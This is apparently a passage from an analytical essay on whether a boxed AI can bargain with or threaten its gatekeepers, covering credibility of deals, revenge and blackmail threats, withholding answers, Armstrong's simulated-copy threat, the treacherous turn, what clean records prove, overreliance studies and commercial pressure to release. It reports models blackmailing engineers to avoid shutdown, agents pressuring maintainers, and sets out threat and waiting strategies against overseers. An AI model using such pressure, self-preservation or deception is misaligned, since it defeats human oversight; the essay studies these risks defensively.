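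People, for their part, often can't tell whether the AI has complied. They can fairly quickly check evidence that it is misaligned, but they may need years to judge whether it did its best on safety research. It could also promise not to seize power and then wait for a better opportunity. *A taxonomy of barriers* treats each side's gains and credibility as factors that roughly multiply, so a deal fails if any of them is zero, but a generous payment can partly make up for doubtful credibility. It therefore suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. This fits the instalment example, where small exchanges succeeded because neither side had to trust the other for long.

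At least one experiment has used real money. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave the AI model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. This suggests that an AI may respond to an offer without caring much about the payment. The experiment did not test whether an AI would keep a promise of its own once nobody could punish it.

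Such deals might also have bad effects. Transformer suggests that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might learn to scheme and save the evidence to sell. Peter Salib, a law professor who favours giving AIs some legal rights, points out that confessing could be a bad bargain for the AI, since its developers may respond by modifying it or keeping it out of use.

A boxed AI would find it even harder to trust the other side, because nearly everything it knows about its situation comes through its operators. If the gatekeeper says she has connected it to the internet, it may be exploring a copy that the laboratory built to see what it would do. It would want to be sure of its release before handing over the treatment, but she would want the treatment first. *A taxonomy of barriers* suggests that a capable AI doing research inside a company might learn enough about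 how hard it is to deceive AIs to recognise a real offer. But an AI with that much outside experience would have much more freedom than a boxed one.

### What evidence would settle the question

A laboratory could test much of this with a harmless model. It would give the model the solution to a difficult puzzle and pay operators real money to obtain it. They would lose part of this fee for each tool they granted the model. Some operators could make only one bargain, while others could trade in instalments. Within each group, half could also reset the model or consult a second one. If instalments led operators to grant many more tools, and resets did little to reduce the number, boxed AIs would be in a stronger bargaining position than Arrow's paradox suggests. Their position would be weaker than the paradox suggests if operators usually got the solution without granting any tools.

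Researchers could also test whether operators will give useful access in return for an answer they already have. The model would hand over the solution without conditions, then ask for a tool a day later. Arrow's reasoning predicts that self-interested operators will refuse, whereas the bribery game suggests that some will agree.

It is much harder to test whether an AI would keep its word after a full release. Researchers could release a model into a convincing imitation of the internet and see whether it kept its promise. Breaking the promise would be good evidence against trusting it, but the model might keep the promise only because it suspected a test.

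## Whether a boxed AI can make a threat that is believed

Most of the doubts about an AI's promises also apply to its threats. An AI that no longer needs its gatekeeper may have as little reason to punish her for refusing as to reward her for helping. If she refuses and the AI stays in the box, it can't carry out any threat that requires it to escape. Yet people do give in to threats, as nearly half of the Colombian mayors did, and an AI could carry out some threats without leaving the box.

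### Threats, warnings and promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) defines a threat narrowly, as saying you will do something that you would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot him is a threat, but telling him that you will call the police is only a warning, since you would want to call them anyway. A promise also binds you to something you may later regret, but the other person can hold you to it or release you from it.

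An AI that tells a power company a transformer will fail within a month is giving a warning, provided the AI does nothing to cause the failure. If the AI says it will one day ruin the engineer who refused it access, it is making a threat.

One of Schelling's examples shows why a threat depends on belief. The first player gets 2 if she does as she likes and the second player lets it pass, 1 if she does what he wants, and 0 if he punishes her. He gets 0 if he punishes her and 1 if he lets it pass, so he will let it pass, and they both know it. His threat works only if she believes that he can no longer let it pass. She then has to choose between 1 and 0, so she gives in.

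Whoever makes a threat therefore needs a reason to carry it out as well as the means. People can create a reason by staking their reputation, signing a contract with a third party, or handing the decision to an agent who will profit from going through with it. Each of these requires an outsider to take part or watch, and a boxed AI talks only to its operators. It could still claim to be vengeful, but Schelling remarks that this option is probably most available to those who really are vengeful.

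The AI might invite the laboratory to inspect its code and confirm that it would retaliate. The gatekeeper would be wise to decline, because a commitment can't influence someone who doesn't know about it. But laboratories have good reasons to study how their models would behave, and that research could make an AI's threats more believable.

A threat may also need a promise to go with it. Schelling observes that threatening to hunt down spies won't get them to reveal themselves unless you also promise immunity to those who come forward. A gatekeeper who gives in puts herself in the AI's power, so she has to believe that it will leave her alone afterwards.

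### What a threat of revenge is worth

In the decision rule used earlier, a threat adds hT to the case for release, where T is the harm and h is the gatekeeper's credence that refusal will bring it. For a threat of later revenge,

h ≤ e × v,

where e is her credence that the AI gets out despite her refusal, and v is her credence that it would then bother to punish her. The product is only an upper limit, because the AI might escape and be unable to find her.

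If the AI gets out anyway, she also faces the ordinary dangers of its release. Suppose these are the same whoever opens the box. Refusing then saves her only (1 − e)dL, where dL is her expected loss from release. If the AI offers her nothing, she does better by releasing it only when

evT > (1 − e)dL.

So a higher e makes the threat more serious and also leaves her with less to protect by refusing.

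Suppose the threatened revenge would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000 and she puts v at 0.1. As before, her expected loss from release is $500,000. If the box is secure and e is 0.02, the threat adds at most $2,000 to her expected loss from refusing, while refusing saves her $490,000 before the threat is counted. Giving in would make sense only if she put e above about 0.83. Even if she were certain that the AI was vengeful (v = 1), e would have to be above a third.

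These figures favour the AI because they leave d, her credence that release will go badly, at 0.5 after she has heard the threat. The threat gives her a good reason to raise d. If d rose to 0.9, e would have to exceed 90 per cent.

The AI could threaten something worse. With the original figures, a T of more than 245 million would be enough even if the box is secure. Schelling says a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe, as when a city threatens long imprisonment for overtime parking. Such doubt gives some protection against human threats, because the punisher usually loses a good deal by carrying out an extreme punishment. It gives less protection against a very powerful AI, which might lose little by being cruel. But a gatekeeper who gives in to tiny chances of enormous harm will give in to anyone who threatens a large enough harm, so there is reason to distrust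 the calculation when T is very large.

A secure box keeps e small, and so does a laboratory that is ready to delete the system after a threat. Revenge would then have to come from a copy or from a later AI with similar goals. The gatekeeper can't rule this out, but to take the threat seriously she would have to believe that that system would learn of the grudge and care about it.

The value of v depends partly on how much power the AI would have once it was out. If it still needed people's cooperation, it could gain by punishing her, since others would hear of it and be more willing to obey. An AI with overwhelming power would be the most able to hurt her but would have the least practical reason to, because it would not need to influence anyone else by doing so. It might still punish her out of spite.

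### When gatekeepers expect one another to give in

Strong security doesn't keep e small if several people can each release the AI. In the earlier laboratory, any of 20 people can do so. Suppose the AI threatens all of them, and one gatekeeper thinks each of the other 19 has an independent 1 in 10 chance of giving in. For her, e is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86 per cent, which is above the 83 per cent at which she should give in too. If her colleagues make the same estimate, all 20 have a reason to open the box.

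Now suppose she thinks each colleague has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving in. Her e is then about 2 per cent, and she and her colleagues refuse easily. The AI and its threat are the same in both cases. The gatekeepers are like bank depositors, who may be content to leave their money in the bank until they expect others to withdraw theirs.

A laboratory can do a lot to protect its gatekeepers from threats. Schelling notes that rotating watchmen, or assigning them in random pairs, protects them from threats as well as bribes. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks, so that nobody has a reason to threaten the driver into opening them. A time lock on a bank vault protects the staff similarly. If release required two people chosen at random that morning, a frightened gatekeeper could not open the box alone, and she would have less reason to fear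 that a colleague would open it.

Schelling also gives the example of trade negotiators who have authority to discuss only cheese and cars, so the other side can't use a threat about some other tariff against them. Similarly, a laboratory could give the people who question the AI no say over its access, and bar those who decide on access from talking to it. Those who decide would still depend on what the questioners told them, so a frightened questioner could do some harm, but she could not give the AI what it asked for.

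### Withholding answers

An AI can stop answering from inside the box, so the operators don't have to estimate e or v.

Schelling remarks that shutting off the utilities removes tenants more easily than threatening to evict them by force. Tenants may count on the landlord being reluctant to force them out. Once he has cut off the water, he doesn't have to do anything more, and the pressure grows each day until they leave. Schelling adds that a series of small threats can be easier to believe than one large one, because the first few punishments show that the rest will follow. An AI could apply this by withholding one answer for each tool the laboratory refused.

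This kind of pressure also shifts the apparent blame to the gatekeeper. In law, the person with the "last clear chance" is the one who could still have prevented an accident after the other person no longer could. If an oracle that plans a hospital's operations stops answering, the gatekeeper may feel that she has that last chance and that patients are suffering because she refuses to release the AI, although it could start answering again at any moment.

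The damage from the AI's silence depends on how much the owners' business relies on its answers and how soon they can find a substitute. Suppose the silence costs the laboratory 10,000 a day, and the laboratory puts its expected loss from release at 500,000. If finding a substitute takes 30 days, holding out costs 300,000 and the laboratory should refuse. If it takes 60 days, holding out costs 600,000 and giving in looks cheaper. But giving in would teach the AI that silence works, so the laboratory should also count the cost of the next demand.

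The AI also takes a risk, because an oracle that refuses to answer until its demands are met shows its operators that it wants something, and they may retrain or replace it. A slow decline in the quality of its answers would be harder to recognise, but it wouldn't work as a threat, because the operators wouldn't know that the AI was asking for anything.

### Exposing secrets

A gatekeeper who would never sell secrets for money, as Robert Hanssen did, may still be open to blackmail over secrets of her own. To threaten her credibly with exposure, an AI has to know something private about her and have a way to tell somebody else. A strict box provides neither. In a looser one, an operator might confide in the AI during a long session, or the laboratory might give it staff correspondence to summarise. If several operators read its output, it could tell one of them about another. Otherwise it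 would have to get out before it could expose anyone, and the limit of e times v would apply again.

Giving in would not make the secret safe, because the AI would still know it and could make another demand. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner, but the prisoner has no convincing way to promise not to inform on him. An AI that sincerely meant to keep quiet would have the prisoner's difficulty. The gatekeeper can end the threat by telling the laboratory the secret herself, and she is more likely to do so if the laboratory has promised not to punish her for what she reveals.

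AI models have attempted blackmail in tests. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic, describes experiments in which models acted as agents with access to e-mail inside invented companies. In the best-known scenario, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced or shut down. Models from many developers sometimes behaved badly in these tests. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) gives the highest blackmail rate as 96 per cent, for Claude Opus 4. The 2025 report stated that Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use, according to passages reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

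The models in these tests had private information and a channel for using it, so they were not boxed. The tests show that a model may attempt blackmail, but because the engineers were fictional, we can't learn from these experiments whether a real person would give in.

Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completed the same test without blackmailing anyone. This improvement is hard to interpret. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it declined to report full results on these scenarios because the model often said it seemed to be in a test. A model can also learn to pass a particular test without becoming much safer elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios of this kind, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

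Other results in *Teaching Claude why* are more encouraging. In one experiment, training on examples in which a model resisted similar temptations cut average misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included reasoning about values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about AIs behaving well, cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of this material resembled the test. That is better evidence of a general change than a perfect score after training on near-copies of the test would be.

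In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from six developers in different simulations and found other failures, including secretly changing code and helping with fraud. They call these early warning signs, but caution that they searched for scenarios in which models would fail.

AI agents have also put pressure on real people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an agent with internet access that pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Lynch and colleagues mention an earlier case, in which an agent published a personal attack on another maintainer after he rejected its code, to make him reverse his decision. Neither agent was boxed, but the earlier case is a reason not to put v at zero, because an AI system did try to hurt someone for refusing it.

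### Threats against simulated people

In *The AI in a box boxes you*, a thought experiment from 2010, Stuart Armstrong imagined a threat that doesn't depend on escape or on a secret. A boxed AI tells its gatekeeper that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that it will put the copies in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, reproduce everything he has experienced since, and torture them only if they refuse to release it. It then asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

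The first part of the threat appeals to his pity, and the last part appeals to his fear for himself, since refusing might get him tortured if he is one of the copies.

The philosopher Adam Elga discussed a similar case in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and that he ought to surrender. By the same reasoning, a gatekeeper who was sure that N copies of her existed should put the chance that she was one of them at N/(N + 1), which is almost 1 for a million copies.

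But she isn't sure that they exist. Let s be her credence that the AI has made the copies and will do what it says. Her credence that refusing will get her tortured is then

h = s × N/(N + 1),

which is always less than s. If s is 1 in 1,000, adding copies can't raise h above 1 in 1,000.

Some philosophers reject this calculation. They think a person should favour possibilities in which more people are in her situation, a principle known as the self-indication assumption. A million copies would then multiply the odds that the copies exist by about a million, raising her credence from 1 in 1,000 to about 99.9 per cent. On this view, the AI could make itself more believable just by claiming a larger number. To prevent this, she would need to lower her initial credence as the claimed number grew, or reject the principle.

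A gatekeeper has good reasons to start with a very small s. A system that has only her typed messages has little information for building a copy of her, and it may not have the computing power to run millions of minds. But even inaccurate copies would be enough if they believed they were gatekeepers deciding whether to release an AI, and she can't check that she isn't one of them.

She could also reply that if she is the original, she can switch the machine off before the torture starts. The AI could answer that it has already predicted her choice and has already tortured or spared the copies accordingly. If she is the original and cares only about what her action causes, she should ignore the threat, because she can't change what has already happened. But if she treats her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, she may still have a reason to give in. Decision theorists disagree about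 which kind of reasoning is right, and a laboratory would do better to have gatekeepers who can refuse without settling the question.

### A policy of never giving in

Many people respond to Armstrong's story by saying that they would switch the AI off. Their willingness to do so could prevent the threat, because an AI that could copy a gatekeeper perfectly could also foresee that she would refuse, and it would have no reason to threaten someone who was certain to switch it off.

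The same policy can help against ordinary threats, even when she would lose less by giving in once the threat has arrived. Suppose a gatekeeper loses 500,000 if she gives in and faces an expected punishment of 800,000 if she refuses. If AIs know that she gives in, they threaten her half the time, and she expects to lose 250,000. If they know that she never gives in, they threaten her only 10 per cent of the time, and she expects to lose 80,000. The policy is better overall, but when a threat does come, she expects to lose 300,000 more than if she gave in. If threats still came more than about 31 per cent of the time, she would do better without the policy.

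The policy therefore works only if it deters the AI, and an AI that expects to be deleted anyway may think it has nothing to lose by making a threat. The AI also has to know about the policy in time. Schelling says that obstinacy or plain disbelief may be the best protection, but only if the other side sees it before committing itself. If the AI has already committed itself to retaliating and the gatekeeper to refusing, both lose.

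A gatekeeper may also be unable to keep to the policy when the threat is to her son. A laboratory could enforce it by shutting the system down automatically whenever it makes a threat. That would be more believable than a personal vow, but it would sometimes shut down a useful oracle by mistake. An oracle that had learned how the rule worked might also stop giving honest warnings, such as one about the failing transformer, because someone might mistake them for threats.

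People who favour the policy usually still want to accept offers that benefit both sides, much as the man with the prediction market defied threats but accepted pledges. Threats and offers are harder to tell apart when an AI stops answering and then offers to start again in return for access. One test is what the AI would have done if it had wanted nothing from the gatekeeper. In this case it would have gone on answering, so its offer is a threat. A new treatment that she would otherwise never have had is a real offer, although accepting it might still be reckless.

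### What would settle the question

A laboratory could learn a lot about e by asking its gatekeepers, in confidence, how likely they think their colleagues are to give in, and comparing the answers with what people do in drills. If the gatekeepers expected their colleagues to give in far more often than they did in the drills, the laboratory could show them the results. In the example of the 20 gatekeepers, showing them the results could be enough to make a threat fail.

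An experiment with small sums could test the same thing more carefully. Each participant would receive a bonus and be told that she would lose it if she refused to open an imaginary box and somebody else in her group opened it. Some people would play alone and others in groups of five or 20. Some groups could talk first, and in others two people would have to agree before the box opened. If people in large groups gave in much more often, and the two-person rule removed most of the difference, the main problem would be fear that somebody else will open the box. The experiment would reveal little about how people respond to threats of violence, which no ethical experiment could reproduce.

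Researchers could measure v in the same imitation internet they would use to test an AI's promises. They would see whether a model punished an operator who had refused to release it, when it had nothing to gain from the punishment.

The threat to stop answering is the easiest to study, because the laboratory can produce the same effect itself. It could switch off its oracle for a week without telling most of the staff in advance, and record what harm this does and how quickly other people and systems take over the work.

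## What a long record of good behaviour proves

A gatekeeper who refuses every offer and resists every threat may still widen an AI's access because it has worked for years without a mistake. The engineer at the power company did this after copying an AI's corrections by hand for three years. She had seen the corrections work, which is better evidence than a promise. But during those years she could have rejected a bad correction, and she gave up that power when she widened the AI's access.

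### Relying on a system and trusting its aims

Her three years are good evidence that the AI can do the job, but weaker evidence about what it is trying to achieve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting someone means relying on them to be competent and willing to do what you trust them to do, while accepting that they might fail you. Philosophers disagree mainly about willingness, because people can be willing for very different reasons.

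In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting people means relying on their good will. We can also rely on people's habits, or on their fear, without supposing that they wish us well. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Customers with nowhere else to go may still rely on the local shop after someone has poisoned food there, because they expect the new security guards to frighten poisoners off.

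A boxed AI's operators are like those guards, and the customers have no reason to expect safe food once the guards go home. The encyclopedia adds that the more you monitor and constrain people, perhaps beyond some point, the less you trust them. A laboratory that checks every answer therefore learns how its AI behaves before anyone trusts it.

Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers ignore the second possibility. That possibility matters for an AI because a system that was merely indifferent to its operators could still do them great harm.

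Critics of Baier reply that we often trust strangers without presuming that they have good will towards us. A laboratory needs to know whether whatever makes an AI behave well will last after release. It doesn't need to settle the dispute over trust, or decide whether an AI can have good will at all. The encyclopedia describes an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. His record is good, but they would not trust him if they knew his motive. An AI that behaved well only to gain wider access would also have a good record, but its motive for behaving well would disappear once it had that access.

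Good will would not be enough either. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. He means well, but nobody entrusted him with decorating. The engineer had trusted her AI to suggest corrections, and direct access to the software lets it do much more. Its record doesn't show whether it would keep to corrections once it had that access.

### How much 500 clean tasks can show

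Bayes' rule gives a way to measure what a record proves. A gatekeeper starts with a 10 per cent credence that her AI is unsafe, and it then completes 500 tasks without a failure. To keep the sums simple, she assumes that a safe system never fails. If an unsafe system fails on a fraction f of tasks, independently each time, her credence that the AI is unsafe after n clean tasks is

0.1(1 − f)ⁿ / [0.1(1 − f)ⁿ + 0.9].

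If f is 1 per cent, an unsafe system would complete 500 tasks cleanly only about 0.7 per cent of the time, so a clean record is strong evidence of safety. If f is 0.1 per cent, it would do so about 61 per cent of the time, and the record is much weaker evidence.

| How an unsafe system behaves | Credence that it is unsafe after 500 clean tasks | After 5,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on 1 task in 100 | 0.07% | Almost zero |
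| Fails on 1 task in 1,000 | 6.3% | 0.07% |
| Never fails until the stakes are high | 10% | 10% |

A longer record makes it easier to detect rare failures, but it doesn't help detect a system that waits for high stakes before misbehaving. If that system and a trustworthy one both behave perfectly while the stakes are low, their records from that period won't distinguish them.

She probably won't know which of the three kinds of unsafe system to fear. If she divides her initial 10 per cent risk equally among them, 500 clean tasks bring the total down to 5.6 per cent, and 5,000 bring it down to 3.6 per cent. After that it hardly moves, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the system that waits, which a record of clean tasks can't detect. She is right to feel safer than she did at the start, but another year of clean tasks would be a poor reason to grant more access.

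### An adviser who waits

Someone with hostile aims can have good reason to behave well for a long time. In *A Theory of Credibility*, the economist Joel Sobel (1985) modelled a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. That second person can show reliability only through actions, and becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. A friend tells the truth in this model, but an enemy may do so too, because a good reputation makes a later lie more damaging. The enemy benefits from lying once the immediate gain exceeds what further honesty would bring.

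Suppose an enemy AI can betray the laboratory only once, because nobody will trust it afterwards. Betrayal is worth 1 to it while it only answers questions, 10 once it can write to a live database, and 100 after full release. Before each new grant of access, there is a 10 per cent chance that the laboratory replaces it. Betraying now is therefore worth 1, while waiting for the database has an expected value of 9 and waiting for release has an expected value of 81. The AI does best by answering honestly until release, as a friendly AI would. Betraying at once would be better only if the chance of replacement at each step were above 90 per cent.

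The prospect of more access keeps this AI honest. If the laboratory never meant to give it more than the first level of access, the AI would gain nothing by waiting.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) find a similar pattern in a model of espionage, in which a target doesn't know whether a spy has made an intelligence breakthrough. The longer the spy does nothing, the more confident the target becomes that there has been no breakthrough, and the more boldly it acts. A spy who has made one then has more to gain by using what it learns. Similarly, a gatekeeper who relaxes after each quiet month may be giving the AI more to gain by betraying her.

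Raising the stakes gradually can help expose hidden aims. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a decision maker who has hidden aims and receives information, like an AI that a laboratory has begun to trust with choices of its own. If the possible conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement for both sides starts with small stakes. They then grow at a rate that leaves a biased decision maker indifferent between behaving well and taking what it wants, so it sometimes reveals its bias early. In the example of the enemy AI, each betrayal would have to be worth about 11 per cent more than the one before. If each were worth ten times the last, every enemy AI would behave well at first and wait for a larger betrayal.

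However, in the same model, a biased decision maker that has behaved well until the last round gets to take what it wants in that round. That may be acceptable between a manufacturer and a retailer, one of the paper's examples, but not if the last round is the release of a dangerous AI. A laboratory can refuse to release the AI, though its owners may have commercial reasons to release it.

### What a reputation does to honest advice

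Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, extends Sobel's model to an adviser who may be biased towards one decision. His formulas show how much an adviser's reputation affects the weight of its advice. Suppose connecting an AI to a database is equally likely to be a good or a bad idea. A good AI gives the right advice nine times in ten, and a biased AI always recommends the connection. If the gatekeeper is 50 per cent sure that her AI is good, its recommendation raises her credence that the connection is a good idea from 50 to 63 per cent. If its record has made her 90 per cent sure that it is good, her credence rises to 83 per cent.

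Morris also finds that a good adviser may start to lie, because recommending what a biased adviser would recommend lowers her reputation even if she turns out to be right. People will then discount her advice on other matters. An honest AI that wanted its operators to believe its safety warnings might therefore never recommend wider access, even where it would be useful. If honest and dishonest systems both have reasons not to ask for anything, a gatekeeper learns very little from the fact that an AI has never asked.

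### The treacherous turn

Bostrom described an extreme version of the waiting enemy in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and called it the treacherous turn. An AI with hostile aims cooperates while it is weak, because its operators would otherwise shut it down or change it. Once it is strong enough that they can't stop it, it turns on them. Its behaviour might even improve as it becomes more capable, because it would better understand what its operators want to see.

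Sobel's enemy loses its credibility when it lies, and its victim can then stop listening. Bostrom's AI acts against its victim only when the victim can no longer respond, so the laboratory could not learn from the experience and trust the next system less.

The argument assumes that the AI has a hidden aim and keeps it. Laboratories retrain and replace their systems, so the aim would have to survive each change or arise again afterwards. Resetting the AI after each run, as Armstrong suggested for oracles, would make a long-term plan harder still. But retraining also makes the record weaker evidence, because 500 tasks completed without misbehaviour by last year's version are only indirect evidence about this year's.

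The AI also needs foresight. The enemy in the example knew how much access it would get, what betrayal would be worth at each stage, and how likely the laboratory was to replace it. A real system might misjudge all of these and betray its operators over something trivial. If it expected replacement within weeks, it would have little reason to wait.

Finally, it needs almost perfect self-control. A system that slips on one task in a thousand has a 39 per cent chance of slipping at least once in 500 tasks, and a 95 per cent chance in 3,000. Self-control and foresight probably improve with general ability. A clean record is therefore better evidence about a weak system than about the strong systems that boxes are meant to contain.

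### Evidence besides the record

The credence in the table's last row stays at 10 per cent only because the gatekeeper has no evidence besides clean tasks. Any result that is more likely from a safe system than from one that waits would lower it.

A laboratory can examine the AI's internal workings for signs of a hidden aim. If an examination raised an alarm for half of all waiting systems and 5 per cent of safe ones, a pass would lower the gatekeeper's credence that the AI is waiting from 10 to 5.5 per cent. That is a larger drop than 5,000 clean tasks could produce against a system that waits. An alarm would raise the credence from 10 to 53 per cent. These rates are invented, and real ones would have to come from trials on systems that researchers already knew to be hiding something.

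The AI's training history is also evidence. A laboratory has more reason to worry if it rewarded answers for impressing people than if it could check whether they were true. Anthropic's results suggest that training on examples of reasoning about values can reduce bad behaviour. But *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives a reason for caution. If an AI is already trying to deceive people, its deception has survived safety training, so there is less reason to expect more training of the same sort to remove it.

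The most direct evidence would come from the AI's behaviour when the stakes appear real. The laboratory could leave what looks like an unguarded network connection within the AI's reach and see whether the AI uses it. If a waiting system had a 20 per cent chance of taking each staged opportunity, independently of the others, it would pass ten such tests only 11 per cent of the time. Ten passes would lower the gatekeeper's credence that the AI is waiting from 10 to 1.2 per cent.

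Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and their test record then mainly shows how they behave when they think someone is watching. If a waiting system recognised all ten staged opportunities, her credence would stay at 10 per cent. The opportunities also may not be independent, because a system that sees through one may see through others built in the same way. Still, the reply to Bostrom is a good one, because a laboratory can learn something about a waiting system by combining several kinds of evidence, though not by counting clean tasks alone.

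### Whether people keep checking

All these calculations assume that the gatekeeper notices every failure. If she checks only one answer in ten and misses the failures in the rest, only the checked answers count as evidence of safety. She will then see a failure only once in 1,000 tasks from a system that fails on 1 in 100. After 500 tasks with no failure seen, her credence that the system is unsafe should be 6.3 per cent instead of 0.07 per cent. If she checked the first 100 answers and one in ten after that, it should be 2.7 per cent.

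*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) builds this problem into a simulation. At each step a user can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or verify it. Users learn the truth about the AI only when they verify. Accepting an answer without verifying it gives them a vaguer impression that leans towards optimism. The simulation counts a population as over-reliant when its users give up verifying and simply accept the AI's answers. The optimism is an assumption of the model, so experiments are needed to find out whether people behave like this.

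The four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* come close to testing it. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI. On the first four, the researchers had the AI argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. After each conversation, the student learned the correct answer.

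The students adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question 95 per cent of the time if the AI had been right on all four earlier ones, 80 per cent if it had been right on two, and 61 per cent if it had been wrong on all four. A good record helped the AI even when it lied. It argued for a wrong answer with 24 of the students for whom it had been right every time, and 23 of them accepted it. The students were unsure about these questions, so some might have switched anyway.

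The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. Students agreed with the AI on the fifth question about 90 per cent of the time, however many of the previous four it had got wrong.

In the third experiment, the AI tried to talk students out of a correct answer that they were, on average, 95 per cent confident in. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and either to talk with the AI or to see only a one-line hint.

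| Share who gave up the correct answer after a conversation | AI had always been right before | AI had always been wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Feedback protected students from an adviser that had been wrong from the start. It seems to have had the opposite effect when the adviser was right four times and then lied, since 67 per cent of students gave in with feedback and 38 per cent without it. The researchers' planned tests did not compare those two groups directly, but the pattern would suit Sobel's enemy, which gains from having its earlier answers checked if it intends to lie only once.

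A bare hint was much less effective than a conversation (17 per cent overall, compared with 42 per cent). In the fourth experiment, students followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83 per cent, compared with 65 per cent), and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

Trust also seems to start high. In the second experiment, students accepted the AI's answers about as readily in the first conversation as in later ones, and the researchers concluded that people begin by trusting an AI and lose trust when they see it fail. When students got feedback, though, they accepted the accurate adviser's answers more often over time, from 80 per cent in the first conversation to 95 per cent in the fourth. So a real gatekeeper may not need three years of good answers before she trusts the AI, and those years may matter more because they give her no reason to stop trusting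 it.

When failures came to light, students had trouble interpreting them. Those who learned that their AI adviser had always been wrong rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. The AI had followed instructions to mislead them. A laboratory that assumed every failure was a mistake could fix the error without noticing that the AI had intended it.

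These students had only five short conversations each, and the rules barred them from looking anything up, so the experiments measured how readily people accept advice more than how often they check it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 per cent of people given fact-checking tools used at least one. But high trust led some participants to accept answers unchecked, and some checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. A warm conversational style also nudged people towards trusting the AI when they were unsure.

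Warnings may not help much. The instructions in the first experiment told every student that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically. Since every student got this warning, the experiment can't show whether it made a difference, but 23 students still accepted a false answer from a previously accurate adviser.

Choosing the right gatekeepers might do more. Across the four experiments, the students who best resisted persuasion scored high on a questionnaire about need for cognition, roughly how much a person enjoys thinking hard. A suspicious nature may be less useful. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people's general tendency to trust doesn't predict how much they rely on AI advice. Its own hypothesis is that people accept bad advice when their trust in the system is high at that moment and reject good advice when it is low.

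### Testing the record and the people who check it

A laboratory could plant errors in an AI's answers to test whether its staff keep checking them. Operators would work with a harmless AI for three months, and researchers would insert an error into about one answer in 200. One group would work as usual, another would hear each week about systems that failed after a long clean record, and a third would earn a bonus for every planted error they caught. The researchers would compare the share of answers each group checked in the first and last weeks. If checking fell sharply in the first two groups but held steady in the third, the laboratory should pay staff for catching errors and stop relying on warnings. It should also give less weight to any record collected by staff who weren't offered a bonus.

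To test what the record alone proves, researchers could train some harmless models to behave well until a particular opportunity appears, and train others normally. Independent teams would try to tell them apart without knowing how many of each there were. Some teams would see only the models' records on several thousand tasks. Others could also read the training history, examine the models' internal workings and stage opportunities themselves.

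The records would show how often the waiting models slip. If most slipped at least once in a thousand tasks, a long record would be good evidence, provided someone checked it. If they never slipped, the result would depend on whether the better-informed teams could identify them. Their success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because an aim that researchers deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

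## Whether commercial incentives lead the owners to open the box

A laboratory may give its AI more access because customers will pay for what the AI could then do, even if the laboratory knows that a clean record can't rule out a hidden aim.

Suppose a firm sells a boxed accounting assistant that gives good answers, but customers' staff have to type in every figure and carry out every suggestion by hand. Customers ask for a version that can read their ledgers, and the firm builds one. It then adds a memory so that the assistant doesn't start afresh each month, and charges more. When the firm starts losing customers to a rival whose assistant also pays invoices, it lets its own assistant make payments. Reading the ledgers and making payments both count as release.

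### What a rival changes

Suppose two such firms each earn $100 million a year from a boxed assistant. Connecting it would bring in another $50 million. Each firm puts the yearly chance of a disastrous error at 8 per cent and the cost to itself at $1 billion, so it expects errors to cost it an average of $80 million a year if it connects. A firm without rivals would keep the box closed. But if only one firm connects its assistant, it also takes $40 million of the other's business.

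| Expected yearly result for a firm ($ million) | Rival stays boxed | Rival connects |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays boxed | 100 | 60 |
| Firm connects | 110 | 70 |

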